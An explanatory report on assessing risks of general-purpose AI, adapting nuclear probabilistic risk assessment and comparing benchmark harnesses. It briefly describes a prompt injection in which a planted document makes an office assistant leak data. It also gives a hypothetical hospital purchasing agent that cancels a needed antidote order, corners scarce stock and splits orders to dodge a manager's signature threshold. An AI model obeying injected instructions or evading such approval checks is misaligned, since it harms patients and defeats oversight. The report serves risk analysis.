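# Assessing the risks of general-purpose AI across architectures, capability levels and threats

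## What is the breadth problem in assessing general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, is a trained model that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system is the model together with the tools, software, permissions and safeguards through which it acts. Risk assessment establishes how such a system could cause harm, and how likely and severe each harm would be, so that a developer or regulator can decide what to do about it. Engineers have assessed the risks of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants for decades, but their methods suit machines whose parts and purpose the assessor knows. A general-purpose AI system has no single purpose. It comes in many builds, it can cause harm in many ways, and its abilities may change with the next release. The breadth problem is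 how to examine all of this with limited time and evidence and still reach conclusions that someone else can check.

### Four steps, on a reactor cooling loop

Nuclear engineers usually define risk in the terms of Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 split the question "What is the risk?" into three. As the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives them, they are what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In symbols,

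R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)},

where each Sᵢ is a scenario, Lᵢ its likelihood and Xᵢ its consequences. The everyday shorthand, likelihood taken together with severity, applies to one scenario at a time, whereas R is the whole set. An assessor can therefore estimate every listed scenario well and still misjudge the risk, because a bad one is missing from the list.

Take a loop of pipe through which a pump drives water to cool a reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, from the agency that regulates American reactors, describes how analysts study such a loop. They begin by identifying hazards, meaning properties or events that could lead to harm. A break in the pipe is one. (The Commission itself keeps the word "hazard" for the outcome to be prevented, damage to the fuel in the core, and calls the break an initiating event.)

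Then they trace the pathways from the break to the damage. An event tree branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works or fails, and each route through the branches is one accident sequence. For each system, a fault tree shows which combinations of smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start and a valve that sticks, would disable it.

The third step is to estimate likelihood and severity. Analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow, then add up all the sequences that end in the same outcome. In an invented example, the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, so a break with no backup happens once in 10 million years. If the pumps also share a power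 supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the accident becomes about eleven times more frequent, even though the pumps themselves are as reliable as before. Analysts therefore pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at a time.

To estimate severity, the analyst also has to model how radioactive material would spread from the building into the surrounding population. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* gives the example result of a one-in-a-million chance that a person living near the plant receives radiation equivalent to a chest x-ray.

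The last step is to compare the result with a limit. One figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used in the 1990s was a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The agency treated its safety goals as general guidance, not as the basis for licensing a particular plant. Even so, the earlier steps are useful because they produce a total to compare with such a limit, and that comparison is only meaningful if the list behind the total includes every accident sequence that matters.

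### What bounds the task, and which bounds disappear

The cooling loop is tractable because its designers know its parts and how they connect. They also know what it is for, so the analyst can start from a well-understood condition, usually a reactor at full power. The analyst also has failure records. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* includes how often pumps in American commercial plants fail to start or fail to run, and a later update from the laboratory extends the data through 2020.

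These bounds make completeness easier to reach but do not guarantee it. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that risk assessments of American nuclear plants considered only damage to the reactor core, although the irradiated fuel in the spent fuel pools was also a serious health hazard. The pools were well known, but analysts had limited their studies to the core. Such omissions can happen more easily with general-purpose AI, which has no equivalent of a plant's complete drawings.

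Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can diagram a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but cannot divide a general-purpose model's neural network into parts that each have a failure rate. The network's internal logic is opaque, and it changes with fine-tuning and new releases. They add that an AI system, unlike a pump, may itself discover and exploit a way of failing that nobody had foreseen.

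General-purpose AI also has no fixed intended use. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) observes that people can use a general-purpose system in ways its designers never anticipated, and that the risks cannot be listed in advance because the uses cannot. There is little experience of operating these systems at scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the catastrophes risk models are meant to anticipate have not occurred, and that near-misses are poorly documented. Assessors do have test results, incident reports and expert opinion, but nothing like the failure records available for pumps.

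Unlike the cooling loop, which does harm when something in it breaks, a language model can also do harm while working properly, such as by writing working malware on request. In *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to measuring safety by whether an AI system meets its intent, because the intent itself may lead to harm to others. An assessor who looks only for malfunctions will miss the harmful things a system does well.

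The loss of bounds is uneven, however. In a reactor study, uncertainty is fairly small for damage to the core and grows as the analysis moves outward to radioactive releases, weather and health effects. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues place the hardest problems at both ends, in the model's internal workings and in the spread of effects through society. The mechanisms tend to be easier to interpret in between, where a system meets its immediate surroundings. For example, an assessor can find out whether a model has permission to send an email even without knowing why it sends one.

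### Architectures, capability levels and threats

"Comprehensive" can mean several things when someone says it of an AI risk assessment, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Breadth can mean that the assessment covers many architectures, that is, many ways of building a model or system. For example, an office assistant might search a store of documents before it answers. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions in such a store. When the assistant later retrieves the document during a routine query, it follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. This attack would not work on the same model without a document store or any means of sending data, so tests of the model alone would not reveal the danger, however many the assessor ran.

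Breadth can also mean that the method works across capability levels, from weak systems to very capable ones. A weak coding model is dangerous mostly because of its mistakes, for instance when a careless developer ships insecure code it wrote. A much stronger model in the same product may write sound code but also be able to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's code. The assessor then has to look for a different kind of harm, even though the product is built the same way.

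Breadth can also mean that the assessment covers many threats, where a threat is a specified way a hazard could produce harm. The model and its ability stay fixed while the route to harm varies. Zanotti and colleagues call language models "multi-hazard systems" because one model can contribute to a misdiagnosis, a financial loss from a wrong market prediction, malware that is hard to detect, and a disinformation campaign. Each threat requires its own experts and evidence, so an assessor can't learn about malware from even a careful study of medical error.

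An assessment can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in the others. A laboratory that runs one hacking test on forty models has covered many systems but only one threat. Being broad in all three senses is difficult because the combinations multiply. Five ways of deploying a model, four levels of capability and fifty threats (modest numbers, again invented) make 1,000 combinations, which would take one person about four years at one working day each. Most of them would be trivial or repeat one another, but the assessor has to identify these before spending a day on each, and the developer may have released a successor to the model by then.

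### What lies outside the system, and what lies outside the list

Any risk from AI depends partly on factors outside the system. Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Zanotti and colleagues apply this division to AI. With a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, exposure is the people and buildings within its reach, and vulnerability is how badly the eruption would hurt them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. A recommender system that picks videos or advertisements is a mild hazard with enormous exposure. A social robot in a care home may also be a mild hazard, and it reaches few people, but those people are easily harmed. The same model can therefore carry very different risks in different places, and an assessment of the model alone leaves out exposure and vulnerability.

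The division is useful in practice when hazards are hard to foresee. Developers can't reduce a hazard that nobody has specified, but they can limit exposure by releasing a system to a small group and observing the effects. Zanotti and colleagues caution that this approach has limits, since some risks may appear only once a whole society uses the system.

Risks also differ in how much assessors know about them. Wisakanto and colleagues sort them by awareness and understanding. Some risks are familiar and well understood, such as a system that exploits a badly written reward in a predictable way. Others are expected but not understood. For example, assessors may foresee a jump in capability but not the form it will take. Experts would recognise other risks at once, but the testing method misses them, as it did with the fuel pools. The remaining risks are ones that no one has thought of.

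This last group makes it impossible to measure coverage, the share of consequential threats that an assessment has examined, because the total includes threats that nobody has imagined and so nobody can count. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established catalogues of attack methods to work from. An assessor can show that one search was wider than another, but not that it covered 80 per cent of the consequential threats.

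### A framework that chooses breadth

Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah built the Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI framework at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment to keep the engineers' four steps even though most of the engineers' bounds are gone. The project first released its workbook in October 2024, and the paper followed in 2025. Probabilistic risk assessment rose to prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates the method's first full-scope use to the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. Wisakanto and colleagues took from this tradition event trees and fault trees, the habit of breaking a scenario into steps, and structured expert judgement for events too rare to have a record. They added a taxonomy of system features to direct the search for hazards, and they replaced point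 probabilities with broad rating bands. Assessors enter each scenario in the workbook with its evidence and assumptions, and the workbook compiles a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an assessor can have depth on a few threats or breadth across many, "but rarely both simultaneously". They chose breadth and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

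Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so their assessment is not independent. The 2025 paper reports favourable comments from expert reviewers and describes the workbook as an alpha version in initial user testing. Reviewers can judge whether a procedure is clear and sensible, but their approval does not establish that assessors who follow it will find the threats that matter. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges several weak points: subjective probability estimates, unforeseen risks, examples that may anchor an assessor's thinking, and the time and expertise that a thorough assessment requires.

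The claimed trade-off between depth and breadth is plausible on grounds of labour alone, but more depth does not always make an assessment more accurate. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted whether more detailed models are worthwhile where data are sparse. Such a model can give a false sense of accuracy, since its results depend heavily on assumptions that lack evidence. An assessor who omits this detail to cover more threats therefore loses little, but the loss is significant where good data exist, as they do for pumps.

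Narrow studies err in a more predictable direction. If an assessor examines only some of the scenarios but estimates those soundly, the result is a lower bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues think many current methods produce this kind of bound. It helps in deciding which known danger to tackle first, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit, which is what the fourth step requires. A broad study does not solve this problem if experts rate its hundred scenarios on instinct. Such ratings give no bound in either direction, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

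Broader coverage may turn an assessment's conclusions into guesswork. It would count in favour of a broad method if its users found serious threats that narrower assessments had missed, before those threats caused harm. It would also count if separate teams given the same evidence reached similar ratings and could explain them, although experts may agree only because they share a mistake.

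## How can one method apply to systems built in different ways?

Separate teams can reach comparable ratings only if they use the same method. But one method may not suit both a chatbot and a model that designs proteins, because they have different inputs and outputs and fail in different ways. Writing a separate method for each architecture would be simpler, but it would prevent assessors from doing several things they need to do.

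### Why assessors want a common method

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessments with the same structure and scales would let regulators compare different AI systems. If one report rates a text model "3 out of 5" for danger and another calls an image generator "moderately hazardous", a regulator cannot tell which system to look at first. Consistent assessments would also let a developer track one system across versions, or check whether a new safeguard had reduced the risk. The developer would repeat the assessment after a major update or the discovery of a new exploit, and at scheduled intervals.

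A product is hardest to track over time when its design changes. A company can replace the network inside an assistant while keeping its name and customers. If the assessment method worked only on the old network, the series of results would end at the change that most needs examining.

Developers can also combine several kinds of components in one system. Wisakanto and colleagues list language and vision models, symbolic reasoning, memory, compilers and the ability to operate a computer. Suppose an agent, a system that takes actions through tools, can run a protein-design model for a user. If each architecture had its own method, security specialists would study the agent and biologists would study the protein model. Neither group would have to examine what a person with no training in biology could do with the two together.

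Very different designs can reach the same dangerous capability. A language model may find a flaw in a program by reading the source code, while a much smaller network may find the same flaw by guiding a search through millions of test inputs until one crashes the program. If an attacker then uses the flaw to break into a server, the harm is the same whichever system found it. A method written only for large language models would miss the smaller network.

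All this explains why assessors want a common method, but it does not show that they have one. The project page for the PRA framework, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes it as suitable for "a wide spectrum of architectures, capabilities, and phases of the AI lifecycle". But Wisakanto and colleagues leave future studies to determine how consistent its results are across contexts and assessors.

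### Describing a system by what it can do

The framework can be applied to systems of different designs because it describes each one under the same four headings, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects. Capabilities are the tasks and functions a system can perform, from recognising patterns to planning. Domain knowledge is its expertise in particular fields, especially those where expertise can do damage, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act, such as access to tools. Impact domains are the areas where harm can occur, namely individuals, society and the biosphere. They derived these headings by asking what any system needs to perceive, process, act within and affect its surroundings, so that the answer would not depend on a particular technology.

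The framework's workbook gives GPT-4 (a language model), DALL-E 3 (an image generator) and AlphaFold 2 (a predictor of protein structures) as examples of systems an assessor might enter. The framework is evidently meant to cover a wide range. The table below applies the four headings to four typical systems. Its entries are illustrations, not findings about any product.

| | Text model in a chat window | Image generator | Protein-design model | Tool-using agent |
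|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasons, writes code, argues persuasively in many languages | Renders realistic scenes from a description; does not plan | Proposes protein sequences likely to have a requested property; does not converse | Plans over many steps, runs code, recovers from its own errors |
| Domain knowledge | Broad and uneven | How people, places and documents look | Deep, in one part of biology | That of its text model, plus whatever it can look up |
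| Affordances | Returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it | Accepts photographs of real people; works in seconds | Downloadable files; users who have a laboratory | Internet access, passwords, permission to change files |
| Impact domains | People who follow bad advice; public debate | Privacy of the people in the pictures; trust in photographs | Human health; ecosystems | Any account, file or machine within its reach |

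The text model and the agent may contain the same network, and an assessor who sorted systems by network design would have grouped them together. They differ mainly in the row for affordances. The protein-design model has almost no agency and could not trick anyone into revealing a password. Its danger depends on the knowledge it contains and on who can obtain both the model and a laboratory. (Whether a protein model such as ESM3 legally counts as general-purpose is a separate question.) The image generator has no planning ability or dangerous expertise, but it can be used to ruin someone's reputation.

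However, the headings do not fit all four systems equally well. Wisakanto and colleagues began from the idea of an agent interacting with the world, and their finer categories reflect this. The capabilities heading includes entries for moral reasoning, persistence of intent and command of several languages. An assessor could write plenty under these about an agent but almost nothing about an image generator, whose most worrying property, how convincing its fakes are, has no entry of its own. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to add hazards suited to the system they are assessing. Two teams may add different ones, so the comparison is likely to be weakest for the designs that least resemble a language model.

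The assessor must also consider how a system is designed. The office assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in a retrieved document was vulnerable because of how its makers put it together. Its document store counts as an affordance under the four headings, but the assessor can record it only if they know it exists.

### The case for assessing a defined use

Many safety engineers would object that nobody can say how safe a system is until they know what it is for and where it will operate. Khlaaf makes this case with a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. The manufacturer therefore states which roads and weather the car can handle, and the assessor looks for hazards within those limits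 and at their edges.

She also draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to assume that assessors must first work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. She argues that the risk of such models is "intractable" to evaluate without a defined envelope, because they have too many applications. She proposes assessing each intended use separately instead.

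One of her worked entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier. The hazard is that the training data under-represent part of the population. It is triggered when someone uses the classifier on a patient whose skin is not white, and the likely effect is that the system misses a cancer. The entry places the hazard in human health, names the end user and the training data, records race as the protected characteristic, and rates the hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The same statistical weakness would be a nuisance in a model that sorts holiday photographs, so an assessor could not have written this entry knowing only that the model classified images well.

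Khlaaf also uses a common form. Her template has the same fields for every application, including the domain, the people involved, the route by which harm could enter and the assets at stake. Her disagreement with the framework is about whether an assessment can begin before anyone has chosen a use for the system.

Engineers have since applied operational design domains well beyond cars. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea to any AI-based system. The paper divides such a domain into parameters, such as altitude or speed, their permitted ranges, and the relations between them. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, so a speed and a turn that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together. Experts struggle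 to write these relations down in advance, and some, such as those involving weather, are "almost impossible to define beforehand".

Their remedy is to derive the domain afterwards from recorded operation. Each recorded condition that belongs in the domain becomes an anchor, and a new condition *x* receives a score between 0 and 1 from each anchor according to how close it lies. The scores combine as

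α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

where αᵢ(x) is the score from anchor *i*. The condition counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If two anchors give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give zero, the total is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, which is inside for a threshold of 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation case.

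### Testing the objection on a model with no settled use

A developer about to release a general text model, both through a paid service and as files anyone can download, would need a separate assessment for each application, but it does not yet know which applications its customers will build. Khlaaf lists seventeen example fields of application, from arts and culture to security and defence. Within human health alone, customers might build a symptom checker, a tool for transcribing consultations and a booking assistant.

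Deriving the operational design domain from data would not help much here, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim it would. Their method needs records of operation, which a new model lacks. It also treats each condition as a point described by continuous numbers, such as altitude and speed. A request to a chatbot would first have to be turned into numbers, and the obvious way to do that is to use another learned model. They keep learned detectors out of their method because such a detector would raise a separate assurance problem and need its own operational design domain.

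Misuse is a bigger problem. A stated domain only restrains operators who want to stay within it, such as airlines or hospitals. Someone who downloads a model to write malware can ignore it, and the developer can no longer stop them.

The approach works much better when an operator controls the system and the job is narrow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, separates agents built for one domain from general-purpose ones. It counts command-line agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet for a wide range of tasks. If an agent only rebooks flights, however, its operator can list the permitted actions and block the rest. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes how such blocking could work in agents built on language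 models. A layer of software checks each plan against the certified domain and removes any part that falls outside it. This domain covers permission as well as physical ability, so a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor may still have to stay out of it at certain hours. Any action outside the domain voids all the guarantees that depend on it.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's files needs to know what strangers could do with them, and so does a government assessing a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Defenders of operational design domains might reply to the case of the unsettled model that if a developer can't say what its product is for, regulators should refuse to approve it instead of inventing a method that excuses the omission. That is a good rule for approving products, but it doesn't help the developer or the government estimate how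 much harm the model could do.

Tying assessment to a use can also lead assessors to leave out some risks. Wisakanto and colleagues warn of this in connection with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given application. To keep the argument manageable, assessors may define a context narrower than the one in which people will actually use the system.

Even so, the objection limits what a general assessment can claim. If a model gives wrong medical answers five per cent of the time, assessors can tell little about the harm until they know whether a doctor checks the answers. An assessment of what a model can do is suited to deciding whether to release it. An assessment of a specific use is better for deciding whether to deploy it, so a hospital that buys a model with an excellent general assessment still has to assess how it will use the model.

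### What does not carry over from one design to another

Assessors can use the same headings for different designs much more easily than they can use the same tests. They can put a written question to a text model and mark the answer. For an image generator, they need people or another model to judge the pictures. They can learn little from a protein-design model's output until someone predicts how the protein will behave or makes it in a laboratory. They have to test an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where its mistakes should do no damage. Scores on these different tests are not directly comparable.

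Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a network, are even harder to transfer between systems. A common one is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as whether a statement is false, from a network's internal activity. Because a probe is trained on one network, it may not run at all on a network with different layers, and even on a retrained version of the same network the researcher has to check that it still detects the same thing. The property itself, such as falsehood, may not exist in a protein-design model.

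Written reasoning is the most tempting kind of evidence because anyone can read it. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an assessor can search these for signs of a harmful plan. Image generators and protein-design models generally don't write out such steps. An assessor who finds no suspicious reasoning in a text model has learned a little. The same finding in a report on an image generator could reassure readers but would be meaningless, because there is usually no written reasoning to search.

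A common method therefore needs common questions and scales, with tests that vary by design. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example in which getting past a system's safeguards is one step towards some harm, and testers who attack a safety filter succeed in 30 per cent of attempts. After weighing the test conditions, the assessor enters the 30 per cent as partial evidence for the likelihood of that step. A team with an image generator would also ask how easily a user can get past the safeguards, but would run its tests on pictures and rate the answer in the same bands.

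The bands can hide differences in the evidence behind them. Two systems may get the same rating even though one team attacked its filter for a month and the other for an afternoon. Comparisons are probably most reliable between versions of one product that the same team tests in the same way, and least reliable between designs that share no tests.

### Choosing the unit of assessment

Even a team with a single product has to decide whether to assess the model alone or the whole system, including its tools, permissions and filters. Assessing the model alone makes sense when a developer is about to publish the model's files and won't control the rest of the system afterwards. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of language models that help to run computer networks, argues for attention to the whole system because reliability depends critically on the controls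 around the model, especially as the model comes closer to being able to change the network itself.

A deployment is narrower still, because it is one system in one setting. If the same assistant answers questions about medicines for pharmacists and for patients at home, it is one system with two deployments. The patients are less likely than the pharmacists to notice a wrong dose.

The unit can also be larger than one system. Agents that interact may coordinate harmfully or compete in ways that tests of each agent alone would not reveal. For example, a purchasing agent might stop ordering from a supplier whenever it reads bad news about the firm. One such agent would do little harm, but ten thousand copies that stopped on the same morning could bankrupt the supplier. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that current approaches often cover one system at a time, and call for ways to model failures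 that many systems share.

The framework's workbook requires assessors to record at the start what the assessment covers. A field called "generational scope" states which versions of a model the conclusions apply to, with examples from Meta's Llama models. The narrowest scope is a single build, such as the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct of 25 September 2024. Wider scopes cover a specific version, a family of related sizes, every Llama 3.2 model, or a whole product series, from Llama 2 through Llama 3. A wide scope saves repeated work, but the same evidence has to support conclusions about more models. The widest scope may include future models, and tests of existing models can't establish how those will behave.

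Another field covers system-level assumptions about the architecture, size, data, intended uses, operating context, plug-ins and safeguards. The workbook's example is a model that retrieves documents before answering and has no direct internet access. If the operator later connects it to the internet, anyone who reads the record can see that the old conclusions may no longer hold. Assessors also note whether they had the model's full files or could only send it requests, and whether the version is fine-tuned or compressed. The form has no separate field for the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, so assessors have to remember to record it among the assumptions.

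### One model, two harnesses

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on that entry. It places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two sets of scores for the same model on the same semi-private games.

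In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories so that earlier work remains usable. "Reasoning effort" sets how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

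| Reasoning effort | Score in Standard harness | Score in Provider Adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores for each harness and come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. The harness also changes what an assessor would conclude about effort. In the Standard harness, the effort setting seems to matter a great deal, though scores do not rise consistently with effort. In the Provider Adapter it hardly matters, partly because scores so close to 100% have no room to vary. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not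 the model*, from the technology news site TNW, notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same explanation.

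Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The adapter score is the better guide for an assessor who wants to know what a model could help someone achieve, because an attacker would have no reason to use the weaker setup. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so they are close to what customers get. The adapter runs also cost less (about $17,000 at maximum effort, against $26,000) and used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

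A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test of a dangerous skill. With a gap like Astra's, the choice of harness would decide whether the promise applied to the same model. Astra's gap may not carry over to hacking or biology, since ARC Prize describes its games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals. But on those games, an assessor who reported the lower score as the limit of the model's ability would have greatly underestimated it.

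Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could study the notes Astra kept, which included a compressed shorthand for the objects in a game and the next moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In the Provider Adapter, the tester cannot see the reasoning that passes between requests. An assessor who relied on written reasoning would therefore have had more evidence about the weaker configuration than about the stronger one.

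ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and therefore as an assessment of a different system from those tested in the other two harnesses.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. A comparison that spread after Astra's release set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had made this comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

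Two teams could enter "GPT-6 Astra, single build" in the framework's workbook, test it honestly and get results of 62.7% and 99.9%. To understand the difference, a reader would need to know the harness, the effort setting and what the model could carry over from one step to the next. A change to any of these is also a reason to repeat the assessment, even if the developer has not changed the model.

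## Can the same method serve weak and highly capable systems?

An old assessment can become wrong when a model improves, even with better record-keeping, because a more capable system tends to cause different harms. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to look for two kinds of hazard in every system. A competence-based hazard arises when the system succeeds at something people do not want, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. An incompetence-based hazard arises when it fails at something people need, such as noticing that an invoice is forged. As a system improves, the balance shifts from incompetence-based towards competence-based hazards. A coding model, for example, makes fewer mistakes as it improves but becomes able to exploit flaws in other people's code.

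Failures are easier to measure than harmful successes, because the assessor knows the right answer and can count how often the system misses it. Assessors can't test for a harmful success until someone has thought of it. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect competence-based hazards to produce the larger harms. That is plausible for deliberate attacks, but less so for a system that controls dangerous equipment, where one mistake may cause great harm.

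Many systems are weak at some skills and highly capable at others. One that plans well but understands side effects poorly can carry out an unsafe plan very efficiently. An average score hides this unevenness. A model that scores 95% on planning and 65% on following safety rules has the same average as one that scores 80% on both, but is probably more dangerous.

### One purchasing agent at three levels

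Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order its medicines. At the lowest level of capability, the agent reads stock counts and fills in order forms. It sometimes confuses boxes with vials, or reorders a drug the hospital no longer uses. The staff know it is unreliable, so a pharmacist checks each order. The hazards are shortages and waste, and an assessor can estimate both from a sample of past orders.

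A more capable agent forecasts demand, compares suppliers and rarely gets an order wrong, so the staff check its work less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weak agent made errors in 5 per cent of orders and the pharmacist caught 95 per cent of them, so 0.25 per cent of orders went out wrong. If the better agent makes errors in 1 per cent of orders and the staff now catch only half, 0.5 per cent go out wrong, which is twice as many. The better agent's skill can also cause harm. If it is told to reduce waste, it may find that the antidote to a rare poison has expired unused three years running and cancel the order. Its forecast is sound, but it fails to account for the hospital's need to keep the antidote for emergencies.

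At the highest level, the agent can predict what suppliers and other hospitals will do. It infers from shipping delays that an anaesthetic will soon be scarce and buys up the region's stock. Its own hospital never runs short, while the neighbouring ones cancel operations. If purchases above a certain sum need a manager's signature, it may split the order into smaller ones. An assessor who tracked only the error rate would see it fall at every level and would rate the most capable agent safest.

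The assessor can ask the same questions about all three agents: what happens if the agent fails, what happens if it succeeds completely, and who is affected. The evidence needed to answer them differs. A sample of orders is enough for the first agent. For the second, the assessor also needs to know how often staff actually check its work. For the third, the assessor also needs a simulated market with other buyers.

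### Scales that run past human understanding

To help assessors place a system, the framework's workbook describes nine-step progressions for general capabilities and for knowledge of high-risk fields. The table paraphrases two of these progressions.

| Step | Richness of the system's model of the world | Knowledge of public security and critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or trivial | Processes security data without understanding it |
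| 2 | Predicts physical effects weakly | Sorts governments and threats into rough classes |
| 3 | Predicts the direct results of its own outputs | Has a basic awareness of institutions and infrastructure |
| 4 | Builds detailed simulations across several fields | Applies standard procedures |
| 5 | Explores alternatives and long-term effects | Analyses complex global scenarios |
| 6 | Models what other intelligent agents may do | Forecasts emerging threats |
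| 7 | Reflects the fundamental nature of reality | Develops new models of governance and security |
| 8 | Extends to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence" | Understands the dynamics of multiple civilisations |
| 9 | Has a world model that humans cannot access | Surpasses collective human understanding |

An assessor can observe the first six steps, at least roughly. The third hospital agent needs something like step 6 in the middle column, and a simulated market would show whether the agent has it.

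Some abilities beyond the human range can still be scored. Chess programs beat every human player, but they can be ranked by playing one another because the rules determine who wins. Engineers could likewise test a system's new design for protecting a power grid even if they couldn't have invented it. But to place a system at step 7 of the middle column, an assessor would need an independent account of the fundamental nature of reality to compare with the system's. It is hard to imagine any observation that would establish step 8. At step 9, the assessor would see only that the system's predictions came true for reasons nobody could reconstruct. The same could be true of a system at step 5 whose reasoning nobody had yet worked out.

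Wisakanto and colleagues offer the scales as "intuition pumps", thought experiments that help assessors calibrate their judgement and imagine how harms might change as abilities grow. An unobservable step can still help by prompting a team to ask what would follow if it could no longer check a system's reasoning, but assessors should not report that step as a finding.

The lower steps have a more practical problem, because systems may not acquire abilities in the order listed. A language model may anticipate an opponent's bluff (step 6) and still misjudge what happens to a glass pushed off a table (step 2), so one team might rate it 6 and another 2. A careful assessor would record both the highest step a system reaches, which matters most for competence-based hazards, and the lowest step it fails, which matters most for incompetence-based ones.

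### What a failed test can establish

Tests of dangerous abilities give a lower bound on what a system can do. If a system writes working malware, the assessor knows it has that ability, but if it fails, the assessor knows only that it failed under those conditions. Wisakanto and colleagues think testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out a system's full abilities, and that under-elicitation (getting less than the system's best performance) is likely to be the norm.

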